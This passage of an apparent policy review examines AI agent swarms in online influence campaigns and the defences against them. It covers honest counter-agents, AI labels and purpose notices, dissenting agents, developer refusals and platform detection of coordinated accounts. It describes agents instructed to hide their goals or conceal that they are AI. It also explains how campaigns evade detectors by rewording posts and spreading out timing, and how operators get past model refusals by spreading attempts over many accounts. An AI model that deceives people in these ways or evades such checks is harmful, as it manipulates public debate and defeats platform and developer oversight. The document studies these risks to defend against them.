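If some hostile groups of agents escape detection, people who want to protect public debate could respond with groups of their own. Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that prosocial swarms can simply counter malicious ones. Platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage, fear or group loyalty, so a manipulator's posts tend to spread further than a careful reply. Honest actors also can't use the deception, impersonation or emotional exploitation that make malicious swarms effective.

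A malicious swarm has an advantage over a single persuasive account because it can make it look as if many strangers agree. The ban on deception denies honest operators this advantage. They have to disclose that they run all the agents, so readers learn nothing from the agents' agreement. An honest group of agents is therefore closer to a team of fact-checkers, who can work in many places at once but have to persuade people with what they say.

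### How well honest argument competes

Honest agents can still persuade people effectively with factual arguments. Experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which models argued for or against conspiracy theories, allow a rough comparison with dishonest agents. When told to use only accurate arguments against the theories, GPT-4o lowered belief by 11.0 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as when it was free to lie. When it was free to lie and argued for the theories, it raised belief by 11.9 points in one experiment and 13.6 in another. The honest debunker and the dishonest promoter were therefore about equally persuasive on average, but they talked to different people, so the experiments did not test them against each other.

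In the first experiment, debunking the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting it moved 7% that far.

Debunking also had more effect than promotion on what people were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After a model had argued for the theory, the share willing to promote it rose by 9 points at most, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking may have the advantage where both kinds of bots compete. This is encouraging if campaigns depend on real people to spread their claims, but a swarm of agents can also post claims itself.

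Honest agents might gain an advantage over time by building a record of being right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions of science, logic and probability with an AI adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't learn it, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a good record made no difference. Readers of political claims seldom get a prompt, undisputed answer, so a record of being right may do little to help an honest agent persuade them.

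The same experiments give some support to the worry about forbidden tactics. Of the strategies advisers used, flattery was most strongly associated with success. An honest agent can be polite, but it can't praise people insincerely to win them over.

Facts also work best against claims that are specific enough to check. In the conversations behind *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that specific factual claims made up about 40% of what the AI said about clearly false beliefs. For beliefs too vague to check, the share was 13 percentage points lower. Honest agents would have less to rebut if a swarm spread general distrust of courts or journalists without making specific claims. A fact-check also can't do much for someone being harassed by a thousand accounts.

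### Reaching people in time

Honest agents can argue openly. In the experiment on universal basic income, open argument had about ten times the effect of covert remarks, but Velez and colleagues paid participants to have that conversation. On social media, people have to ask for a correction or come across one.

Many people ask chatbots to check facts. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). But the answers often reach small audiences. *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X, describes the service as widely adopted but "shallowly used".

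A correction attached to a post can reach everyone who sees the post afterwards. On X, volunteers called Community Notes contributors propose short notes with sources, and the platform displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened, and 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one.

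A rough calculation shows how much the delay matters. A study that X's own staff cite found that reposts fall by 46% once a note is attached. If 20% of reposts would normally come after that point, the note prevents

0.20 × 0.46 ≈ 9%

of all the reposts that the post would have received. A note that appeared halfway through would prevent 23%.

AI can write good fact-checking notes, but quality alone doesn't get them displayed. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a model write 1,614 notes on X over three months and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X told raters which notes came from AI. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. X publicly displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18%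 of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

AI writers have since become faster. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company that runs X, describes the company's AI note writer. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of all displayed notes, and on posts where another writer also proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time. It works only on posts that users have questioned, so it can do little about a campaign that nobody has noticed.

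### Contests between simulated campaigns

Researchers have staged direct contests between helpful and hostile agents mainly in simulations, where language models also play the public. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) reports the most balanced of these contests. Two campaign agents, one arguing for a claim and one against it, could each deliver 250 messages to a network of 30 simulated people over 25 rounds. The people also read each other's posts and rewrote their own opinions every round. A separate model then scored those opinions from −1 (rejects the claim) to +1 (accepts it). The 992 runs covered eight claims, some false, some contested and some well supported.

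On the false claims, opinion never moved towards the falsehood, whichever side campaigned. This is weak evidence that honest agents can offset hostile ones, because some agents assigned to argue for a falsehood mostly argued against it, and a hostile operator would choose a model that followed instructions. The agent assigned to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97% of its messages, and the agent assigned to deny that vaccination has reduced child deaths argued that it has in 58%.

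On the three contested claims, both agents mostly argued their assigned sides. Each moved opinion toward its side when it campaigned alone. When they competed with equal resources, they largely cancelled each other out, and the result fell between their solo results or close to zero.

Timing made some difference. The agent arguing that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions gained 0.15 points when it campaigned early and its opponent late, but only 0.03 when both campaigned late. The opposing agent generally did better when both campaigned at the same time. This suggests that opponents of a campaign should respond while it is running, though the overall advantage of campaigning at a different time from the rival was barely distinguishable from chance.

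In one simulation, early corrections also helped when malicious bots outnumbered correcting bots three to one. *Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) modelled six online communities in which 15% of accounts were malicious bots and 5% were bots that corrected them. Early factual corrections reduced the number of users who believed and spread false stories in business, politics and technology, and worked better there than corrections told as personal stories. Neither kind helped much in entertainment. Later corrections had little effect in most communities, and some made matters worse in politics. Qiao and colleagues tested only that ratio of bots, and they assumed that reading corrections makes users harder to fool.

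*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 runs on 55 policy statements, with either one persuader or two opposing ones. A lone persuader generally pulled the other agents towards its position. With two, the agents ended up much closer to the opinion their underlying model gives when nobody tries to influence it. If people behaved like this, a well-meant group could protect existing opinions without winning the argument. That would help if most people were already right, but do little if they already believed something false.

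All three simulations probably make the task too easy for honest agents. Nasim and Fay found that their simulated public drifted towards the evidence even without a campaign. On the MMR claim, this drift accounted for about two-fifths of the change during the contest and could be wrongly credited to the debunkers. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) recommends using such simulations to narrow down ideas before field trials, because they can supplement experiments with people but not replace them. The field experiment proposed earlier for groups of agents could provide a real test if it also gave some communities a labelled team of honest agents.

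### Labelled defensive agents

Despite their doubts, Schroeder and colleagues would allow a limited kind of defensive agent, which posts openly labelled replies where manipulation gets past other defences. They call it "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" and attach strict conditions:

- Independent overseers supervise the agents.
- The public can inspect the criteria for deciding that a campaign is manipulative.
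- A clear watermark identifies everything the agents post and who is behind it.
- The agents step in only where someone has detected and verified manipulation, and they post precisely instead of in bulk.

The last condition conflicts with the need for speed, because verifying that a campaign is manipulative takes time and the simulations suggest that late corrections achieve little. Schroeder and colleagues would also let the agents warn communities about expected manipulation before a campaign takes hold. This saves time, but the agents would be acting before there is anything to verify. At that stage, general advice on recognising manipulation would be easier to justify than replies to particular people.

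The conditions on oversight and criteria exist mainly because governments could use defensive agents to suppress dissent or promote whoever is in power. A wave of genuine protest can look much like a coordinated campaign, and a government has a motive to treat it as one. A watermark would let protesters know that the state was answering them, but it wouldn't stop hundreds of state agents from replying to every post. Independent overseers would need the power to switch the agents off, which they are least likely to have in the countries most prone to abuse.

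Community Notes meets several of these conditions without giving the decision to a government. The scoring algorithm and data are public, the rating form identifies AI-written notes, and human raters decide which notes readers see. X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, based on the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% may submit 500. But X also runs the largest AI writer on the system, so its oversight is not fully independent.

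The other danger is that defensive agents crowd out people. If they flooded a platform, Schroeder and colleagues warn, human voices could vanish among synthetic ones, which is the outcome the agents were meant to prevent. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and their figures partly support this. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. But if the company's AI writer produced 52% of them, everyone else produced

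1.86 × 0.48 ≈ 0.89

times as many as before. Since "everyone else" includes other AI writers, the human contribution may have fallen by at least a tenth. The two figures come from different months, so this is only an estimate, and X's readers still got far more notes overall.

Agents could instead help people to answer in their own words. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which social media users wrote replies to vaccine-sceptical posts. AI assistance made the replies seem more effective while largely preserving the writers' voices, and people who thought their replies were effective were more willing to post them. The trial measured how effective the replies seemed, which is weaker evidence than a change in readers' opinions. Still, when many people each choose to reply, their agreement is real, and an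 honest group of agents can't provide that.

### What IO Factory can tell defenders

Defenders rarely see a whole hostile campaign, because platforms restrict access to their data and the evidence is scattered. Schroeder and colleagues therefore think simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave. Olejnik and colleagues built IO Factory, a simulator of influence campaigns, partly for this purpose.

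IO Factory keeps a record of each post's path through a simulated platform. The record shows which account published the post, which simulated civilians could see it, which of them came across it, how a language model judged it, and whether it changed a civilian's score on the topic. An investigator can start from an overall result and trace it back to individual posts. These scores, called belief variables, move by the product of several factors, one of which is a rate that the researchers set for each topic. Suppose that a post's persuasiveness is 0.6, the civilian's trust in its source is 0.5, the judge's confidence is 0.8, the rate is 0.1 and the other factors are 1. The score then moves by

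0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 points.

If the researchers set the rate at 0.2 instead, the same post moves the same civilian's score twice as far. These values are invented, but they show why a change in the scores isn't evidence about people. The size of the change depends on numbers that nobody has checked against human behaviour.

Repeating the simulation doesn't solve this problem. Olejnik and colleagues ran each main design 13 times with the campaign and 13 times without it, and the shifts were highly statistically significant. This shows that the software gives consistent results under its own rules, but it doesn't establish that those rules are right. One open model, Gemma 4, both wrote the posts and judged how persuasive they were, so it may have rated them as more persuasive than human readers would. The largest run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts, tested only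 whether the software could handle that many agents.

IO Factory is more useful for questions that don't depend on persuasion. Defenders can use it to practise tracing a campaign or to check whether a detector finds accounts they know are coordinated. Olejnik and colleagues also plan to add counter-campaigns, but there too the update rule would largely determine whether honest agents appeared to win.

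### Publishing tools and results

A simulator that helps defenders rehearse could also help attackers. The paper on IO Factory has no section on misuse or on releasing the code, although it proposes developing the framework as shared research infrastructure.

The main argument for sharing such tools is that the alternatives are worse. Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues (2026) point out in *BotVerse* that releasing hostile agents among unsuspecting users means deceiving them and interacting with them without their consent, which were the main objections to the Zurich experiment. Simulations avoid both problems. Sharing the tools also lets other researchers find mistakes, and well-funded operators can build their own whether or not academics publish theirs.

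The argument against is that less capable operators can't do so as easily. They would learn little from IO Factory's forecasts, because its belief variables don't describe real people. Its software for coordinating many accounts is a more immediate concern, since it could be useful even to someone who ignored the forecasts. The balance would also shift if researchers calibrated the simulator against real behaviour, which would make it far more valuable to defenders but would also let an attacker test a campaign in private.

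Researchers could therefore publish their results, limitations and measurement methods, and give only vetted colleagues access to the software that runs campaigns and to any calibrated version. This would slow down independent checks, and somebody would have to decide whom to trust. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a working campaign system, but not for ordinary findings about persuasion.

Costello and colleagues' experiments show how published findings can help defenders as well as attackers. They first used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, then found that the ordinary version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. An attacker could learn from this that removing the safeguards was unnecessary, but developers and the public learned that the safeguards weren't working and that an instruction to be accurate would help. A newer model, GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory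 in only 21% of conversations, even with permission to invent evidence. Without published tests, outsiders could not have compared it with the three rival models that mostly complied.

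## Safeguards in the design of agents and models

Designers can limit the influence of a group of agents by telling users more about the group, letting the agents disagree, or giving users more control. The companies that develop the underlying models can refuse to help manipulators and close their accounts. Researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards, mostly with a single chatbot.

### AI labels and fuller notices

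A notice can tell users that the agents are AI, that one operator runs them all on one model, or what the operator wants them to achieve. An AI label on its own seems to do little to make messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise differed by 0.11 points between people given the AI label and people given no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

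People noticed the label, and nearly all of them believed it. Many would not otherwise have known that AI wrote the message, since only 31% of those who saw no label guessed it. But the messages relied on evidence, which readers can judge regardless of who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues think a label might matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals, which agents with invented life stories would use.

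Earlier studies reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found more mixed results. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI than when the same arguments were labeled as coming from a person. However, people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in opinion directly.

A notice about a chatbot's purpose works better than a label that only identifies it as AI. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the European Union's "AI-generated" label and a banner that stayed up during the chat. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would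 argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label gave people little new information, because at least 98% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The fuller notice roughly halved the persuasive effect, and the estimated effect was smaller for all 60 policies.

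It isn't clear which part of the fuller notice made the difference. Everyone knew that the chat came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so they had reason to expect persuasion. The fuller notice may have mattered mainly because it revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its attempt to persuade. That would fit Costello and colleagues' finding that a plain warning made no clear difference to conspiracy believers, although the two experiments covered very different subjects.

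People who saw the fuller notice found the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable, and they supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A health service that disclosed its purpose might face the same reaction, and a dishonest operator could avoid it by lying. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, so the experiment can't show how many people would have ignored the chatbot or left. The notice may become less effective as people get used to it.

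Labeling an agent as AI should tell people more when they would otherwise take it for human. In a pilot for *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), agents told never to reveal that they were artificial scored 5.43 out of 7 for how human they seemed. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* argues that people are usually reluctant to copy AI, and that hiding an agent's identity removes the protection this reluctance gives them. Operators are least likely to label their agents when doing so would most reduce their influence.

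### Telling people that the agents share an operator

Researchers have not yet tested whether it helps to tell people that one operator runs a group of agents on one model. They have tested a notice stating the AI's purpose, but only with a single chatbot. Research on how people judge agreement suggests that a brief notice about a shared operator would help some users and have no effect on others.

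*Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* describes an experiment with mock social media posts, some of which agreed because they drew on the same source. Only about a third of participants responded differently to shared and independent sources. Three-quarters of that third found independent agreement more persuasive, and the rest found shared-source agreement more persuasive. In the whole sample, therefore, about

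1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

of people discounted agreement from a shared source, as they should, and about one in twelve did the opposite.

According to *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, people gave shared-source and independent agreement similar weight when they had seen only a few claims, and began to favour independent agreement as they saw more. A chat with three agents may be too small for this preference to appear.

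People can also overlook that outputs which agree come from the same AI system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw separate outputs for different kinds of data and treated agreement between them as confirmation, even though both came from the same model and could easily share its errors.

A useful notice would therefore explain why it matters that the agents share an operator. A researcher in Scimex's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* says that people recognise a true consensus more easily if someone explains where the information came from and how the original sources reached their conclusions. The notice could state that all the agents follow one set of instructions, so their agreement adds no evidence, though users may still feel outnumbered.

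Lee and Lee propose adding similar information to the chat. The screen would show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and would mark places where they reuse the same evidence. An agent that changed its position would leave a short record of the reason. An honest record for Yuu, the scripted fellow listener, would have shown that its instructions changed at the third turn. Lee and Lee have not tested these ideas, which also depend on the operator filling in the records truthfully.

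### Dissenting agents and balanced panels

A dissenting agent reduces the pressure of a unanimous group, but it can also make people ignore good advice. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment with three AI advisers shows both effects. The table covers only cases where the person initially disagreed with most of the advisers.

| Prediction | Advisers' majority right: person switched to it, unanimous / split | Advisers' majority wrong: person kept the right answer, unanimous / split |
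|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

When one adviser dissented, people stuck to their first answer more often, whether or not it was right. In these cases of initial disagreement, their final answers were no more accurate with a split panel than with a unanimous one. The pattern may be partly due to harder questions, but it suggests that a dissenter makes people harder to persuade without making them better at telling good advice from bad. This resistance is useful against a propagandist, but less so in a health programme, where Yuu's refusal to be persuaded also weakened sound advice about meals.

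People became more accurate after hearing from five advisers when four agreed and one dissented. When the advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split left people uncertain.

An operator can also fake dissent. Lee and Lee warn that a group could include crude or extreme opposition, which would irritate users and strengthen the belief the operator wanted to protect. A dissenter who gradually comes to agree with the group may be worse than no dissenter. In their experiment on factual questions, people who watched opposition spread from one agent to the next ended up more confident than people who faced a single steady opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement feels like accumulating evidence even when there is no new evidence.

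Designers could give every agent a different perspective instead of adding one dissenter. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, recommend showing users several personas side by side, because a single polished answer discourages them from comparing arguments. Their review finds that researchers have tested such systems mostly with automated measures or expert ratings, and seldom with ordinary users. The personas also usually run on one model, so they may share its political leanings and blind spots. They can drift from their assigned characters within about eight turns, so a balanced panel could converge on one view during a long chat.

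Balance can also mislead people. If one agent argued for every medical claim and another argued against it, well-established facts would look like open questions. A panel of different models that each give their own answer avoids this, because users see disagreement only when those answers differ.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how often independent advisers should disagree. Suppose that three advisers each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree only when all are right or all are wrong, which has a probability of

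0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37.

The probability that they would agree on five such questions in a row is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. A panel that never disagrees on hard questions is therefore probably not independent. An auditor could check for this, after allowing for easy questions, on which even independent advisers often agree. But an operator could defeat the check by scripting a few harmless disagreements.

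Users also need to know that some disagreement is normal. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two advisers will dissent in about 61% of cases.

### Questions, pauses and control for the user

Agents that ask questions leave more of the reasoning to the user. Lee and Lee cite research on single agents in which questions encouraged critical thinking and reduced blind conformity. Nobody has shown that the same holds when several agents ask the questions, and questions can also steer people. In Song and colleagues' experiment, for example, an agent could ask a supporter of self-driving cars, "What aspects of self-driving cars do you find most appealing or beneficial?" An agent could instead ask a more open question, such as what might change the person's mind in either direction.

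Lee and Lee also suggest slowing people down when agents quickly agree with one another, for example by asking people to justify their opinion before they see who agrees. Writing down an answer first greatly reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, where students judged the lengths of lines they had seen for themselves. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also recorded an answer before the advice, but they usually switched when all three advisers disagreed with them. A pause may help mainly when people have good grounds for their own answer.

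Users could also choose the agents' goal, change it later and leave at any time. The software has to send a new goal to every agent at once, so that none keeps arguing for the old one. A single "stop" should likewise silence the whole group, with no final appeals from its members. None of the experiments with groups tested these controls. The controls would probably help people who already feel uneasy more than people who haven't noticed any pressure. An operator could also weaken the controls by offering only goals that suit its own interests.

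### How firm the age finding is

Song and colleagues have limited evidence for their call for stronger protection of younger users. Among people who talked with three agents about violent video games, opinions changed about 0.26 points less on the six-point scale for each additional ten years of age. The trend was similar when three agents disagreed with the participant, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Age had no clear relationship with opinion change in the groups with one or five agents.

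The paper nevertheless says that younger people were more susceptible in every group and on every topic. The groups were small and included only adults, so the experiment can't show how a 14-year-old would respond. Designers also can't assume that AI labels would protect young people, because Gallegos and colleagues found that older people were the ones who responded more negatively to an AI label than to a human one.

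A better reason to protect children is that they are less able to understand and consent to staged agreement among agents. A designer could give users under 18 a single agent, or several agents with separate jobs that never side together against the user. This requires checking users' ages. Users can easily lie about their birth date, and stricter checks collect personal data that a health programme might prefer not to hold.

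### What model developers can prevent

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid influence operations in their usage rules, and both have closed accounts that ran them. These operations are hard to recognise from a single request, because one for three encouraging characters looks the same whether the characters will appear in a clinic's app or pose as members of the public. Monitoring an account over time reveals more, such as the Kenyan operator's repeated requests for posts in bulk.

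Refusals help, but software can keep asking. In Costello and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 tried to promote a conspiracy theory in 21% of conversations. If every new attempt had the same chance of success, an operator who wanted 100 such conversations would need about

100 / 0.21 ≈ 476 attempts.

The refusals alone would not stop a determined operator, but 376 refusals on one account would be a clear warning to anyone monitoring it. The operator could avoid this by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

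Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for. In 2025, developers differed on whether to cover persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it in its Preparedness Framework in April and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations instead. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion that year.

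Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments and OpenAI's tests on posts from r/changemyview both examined one model at a time, so they could miss the pressure that several agents create by agreeing. A developer could check for this pressure by repeating the comparison of one agent with three, using its own model. The developer could also split a request for fake supporters into innocent-looking parts and test whether the model or the monitoring system detects it.

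These safeguards do not cover open-weight models that operators run on their own computers, as in several recent campaigns. A developer can train such a model to refuse, but users can retrain it or strip out the refusals. The operator also decides whether to include notices and dissenting agents.

### A stop-smoking chat, redesigned

An imaginary clinic's app has three agents, Maya, Tom and Priya. Maya says it quit smoking two years ago. Tom pretends to be quitting alongside the user, doubts that nicotine patches work, and changes its mind on the third day. Priya, the coach, tells the user to stop smoking completely on Monday. If the user hesitates, all three object in turn and praise each other's points.

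The clinic chose Monday and patches before the chat began, but it seems to the user that an experienced friend, a fellow beginner and an adviser each reached that conclusion. The redesign gives each agent a task instead of a vote.

| Original chat | Redesigned chat |
|---|---|
| Maya describes an invented past as a smoker | Maya passes on accounts from real former smokers who agreed to share them |
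| Tom pretends to quit and scripts a change of mind | Tom helps the user practise, for example by offering a cigarette at an imaginary party |
| Priya sets the date and the others back it | Priya explains the options and asks which one the user prefers |
| All three answer every doubt | One agent answers, and the user can call on the others |
| Each agent urges a departing user to stay | One "stop" ends all messages |

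Before the first chat, the app shows this notice: "Maya, Tom and Priya are one AI program run by this clinic. It aims to help you reach the goal you choose. None of them has ever smoked, and their agreement counts as one opinion." The app keeps the names because they make it easy for users to find the right kind of help, and it keeps a short reminder on the screen.

Suppose the user smokes a cigarette on the ninth day. In the original chat, Maya would claim to have done the same, and all three agents would insist on restarting the attempt to quit at once. In the redesigned chat, Priya asks what led up to the cigarette and whether the plan still suits the user. Tom can rehearse that situation with the user, and Maya can share an account from someone who slipped and later quit. The user still has company at any hour, but the agents no longer all press for the same thing.

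Real stories can also mislead if the clinic picks only the successes. If 60 of 200 contributors were still not smoking after a year, a user who heard only from those 60 might think nearly everyone succeeds, when 30% did. Maya should therefore give the 30% figure and include some accounts from people who relapsed.

The redesigned chat may well be less persuasive. In the British experiment, disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect. That result may not carry over to the clinic, because the experiment's chatbot had been told to hide its goal, whereas the clinic's users choose their own goal. The clinic could test whether the redesigned chat still needs three agents by comparing it with a single honest agent and checking how many users of each are still smoking six months later.

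## Safeguards by platforms and governments

Covert operators have no reason to adopt the clinic's notices or its single "stop" button, so platforms and governments have to limit hidden groups of agents. Platforms can search for accounts that act together and make fake accounts harder to open or less profitable. Governments can require disclosure and fine operators who break the rules, but only if those operators are found.

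### How platforms detect coordination

Detectors search for coordination, which *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) defines as an unexpected or suspicious similarity between users. People can coordinate by hand, without automation. According to *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), signs of coordination include identical text, matching posting times, and several accounts promoting the same hashtags, users or links.

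A typical detector compares every pair of accounts and counts their matches, such as sharing the same news story. Two strangers often match once, but fifty matches, each within a few minutes, are hard to explain by chance. Platforms can also compare devices and internet addresses, which outside researchers rarely see.

Agents weaken these signals because a language model can easily reword every post. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts had already changed their posting intervals and language to imitate real communities. Reading the posts one at a time is no substitute, because people recognise AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, according to research cited in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026).

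Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) report the most informative test in *TeleTwin*. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, which are feeds that one publisher sends to subscribers. They then added invented campaigns to a copy of the data, so they knew exactly which channels were fake. Each fake channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four posts that promoted the campaign's claim.

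The table shows how often a detector would rank a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Signal | When the campaign leaves the signal in place | When the campaign avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% (copied posts) | 36–53% (each channel rewords the post) |
| Posting times | 95–97% (all within five minutes) | 42–54% (spread over six hours) |
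| Shared links | 100% | No better than guessing |
| Similar wording | 86–93% (reworded, but with distinctive names) | 74–80% (vague claims without such names) |
| Similar meaning | 100% (four campaign posts a day) | 87–94% (one vague campaign post a day) |

Comparing the meaning of posts worked far better than the older methods, even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The 87–94% in the last row is misleadingly good. Real channels greatly outnumber fake ones, so a few suspicious-looking real channels are enough to fill the top of the list. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake.

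The detector's formula explains why. It scores the tie between two channels as

matching posts / √(posts by the first × posts by the second),

and then adds up each channel's five strongest ties. Suppose that every campaign post matches one post from each of the other fake channels. With four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day, a channel publishes 98 posts a week, of which 28 match. Each tie is 28 / 98 ≈ 0.29, and five of them add up to about 1.4. With one campaign post a day, each tie is 7 / 77 ≈ 0.09, and the total is about 0.45. In one week of July 2025, the typical real channel scored 0.14, but a tenth of real channels scored 0.44 or more. The quiet campaign disappears among them.

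This kind of detection still helps somewhat because it forces operators to slow down, and a quieter campaign has less chance to persuade. But 300 accounts that each push a claim once a day would together publish 300 posts a day.

### What the error rates mean for genuine users

Real movements also produce bursts of similar posts. Union members may all share a petition within an hour because the union has just emailed it to them. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) mentions memes, viral trends and hashtags as cases where people act alike without planning to. In *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025), the cluster with the most suspected accounts seemed innocuous, and those accounts appeared to behave much like ordinary users.

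News can have the same effect. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the Telegram channels posted ten times as many messages about the region's conflicts as on a typical summer day. Even over the whole six months, a tenth of the forwards that Antonakaki and Ioannidis could trace came within about two minutes of the original post.

To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest quiet campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of real channels as well. With ten fake channels among 195 real ones, that means about

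0.166 × 195 ≈ 32 real channels

for every 8 fake ones. The errors also fell unevenly. The detector flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector based on similar wording had a different bias. During the war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but both detectors tended to suspect communities whose members relay the same sources.

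Even a very accurate detector can flag more people than agents if agents run only a small share of accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports up to 98.46% accuracy in spotting individual AI-driven accounts. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, agents run 1% of them, and the detector is equally accurate for both kinds. It would catch 9,846 of the 10,000 agents but also flag 1.54% of the 990,000 people, or 15,246. About 61% of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

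Detectors would probably perform worse on a live platform. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests overstate detectors' performance because they use randomly sampled accounts, and recommends testing on genuine users who post as often as bots do. It also warns that detectors often fail as bot personas evolve. A system that learns from its own mistaken flags could suppress legitimate minority voices.

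Detection may also get harder as ordinary people use AI to write. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated their test in a simulation where a language model wrote every post, including those from channels meant to represent genuine users. Those channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, and no detector could pick out the campaign. The simulation exaggerates the problem because all its channels used one model and reacted to the same headlines, but real users who rely on a few popular chatbots would also produce more similar posts.

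Because detectors make errors like these, platforms should use them to choose accounts for human review, not to remove accounts automatically. Schroeder and colleagues want continuous monitoring with public audits, prompt disclosure when a platform flags an account, and a way to correct mistakes. Monitoring would cover who is posting and whether they are independent, so nobody would have to judge which opinions are true. Governments could enforce compliance by barring platforms that refuse from app stores or advertising markets. Schroeder and colleagues admit that a government could use that power selectively against platforms it dislikes.

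### Limits on accounts and proof of personhood

A platform could limit how many accounts one operator may run. With a limit of five, a network of 300 accounts would need

300 / 5 = 60 separate identities.

A limit on accounts per operator is hard to enforce because covert operators hide which accounts they run. Operators can also buy accounts that other people opened, as IntelEye says it did. A strict limit would also inconvenience a charity that runs accounts in 20 languages. Platforms could let organisations exceed the limit if they publicly link their accounts, which a covert operator couldn't do without revealing itself.

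Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees as another deterrent. At $1 a month, 300 accounts would cost $3,600 a year, which a political campaign can easily afford. Such a fee would do more to deter networks of a million crude bots, but genuine users in poor countries would find it hardest to afford.

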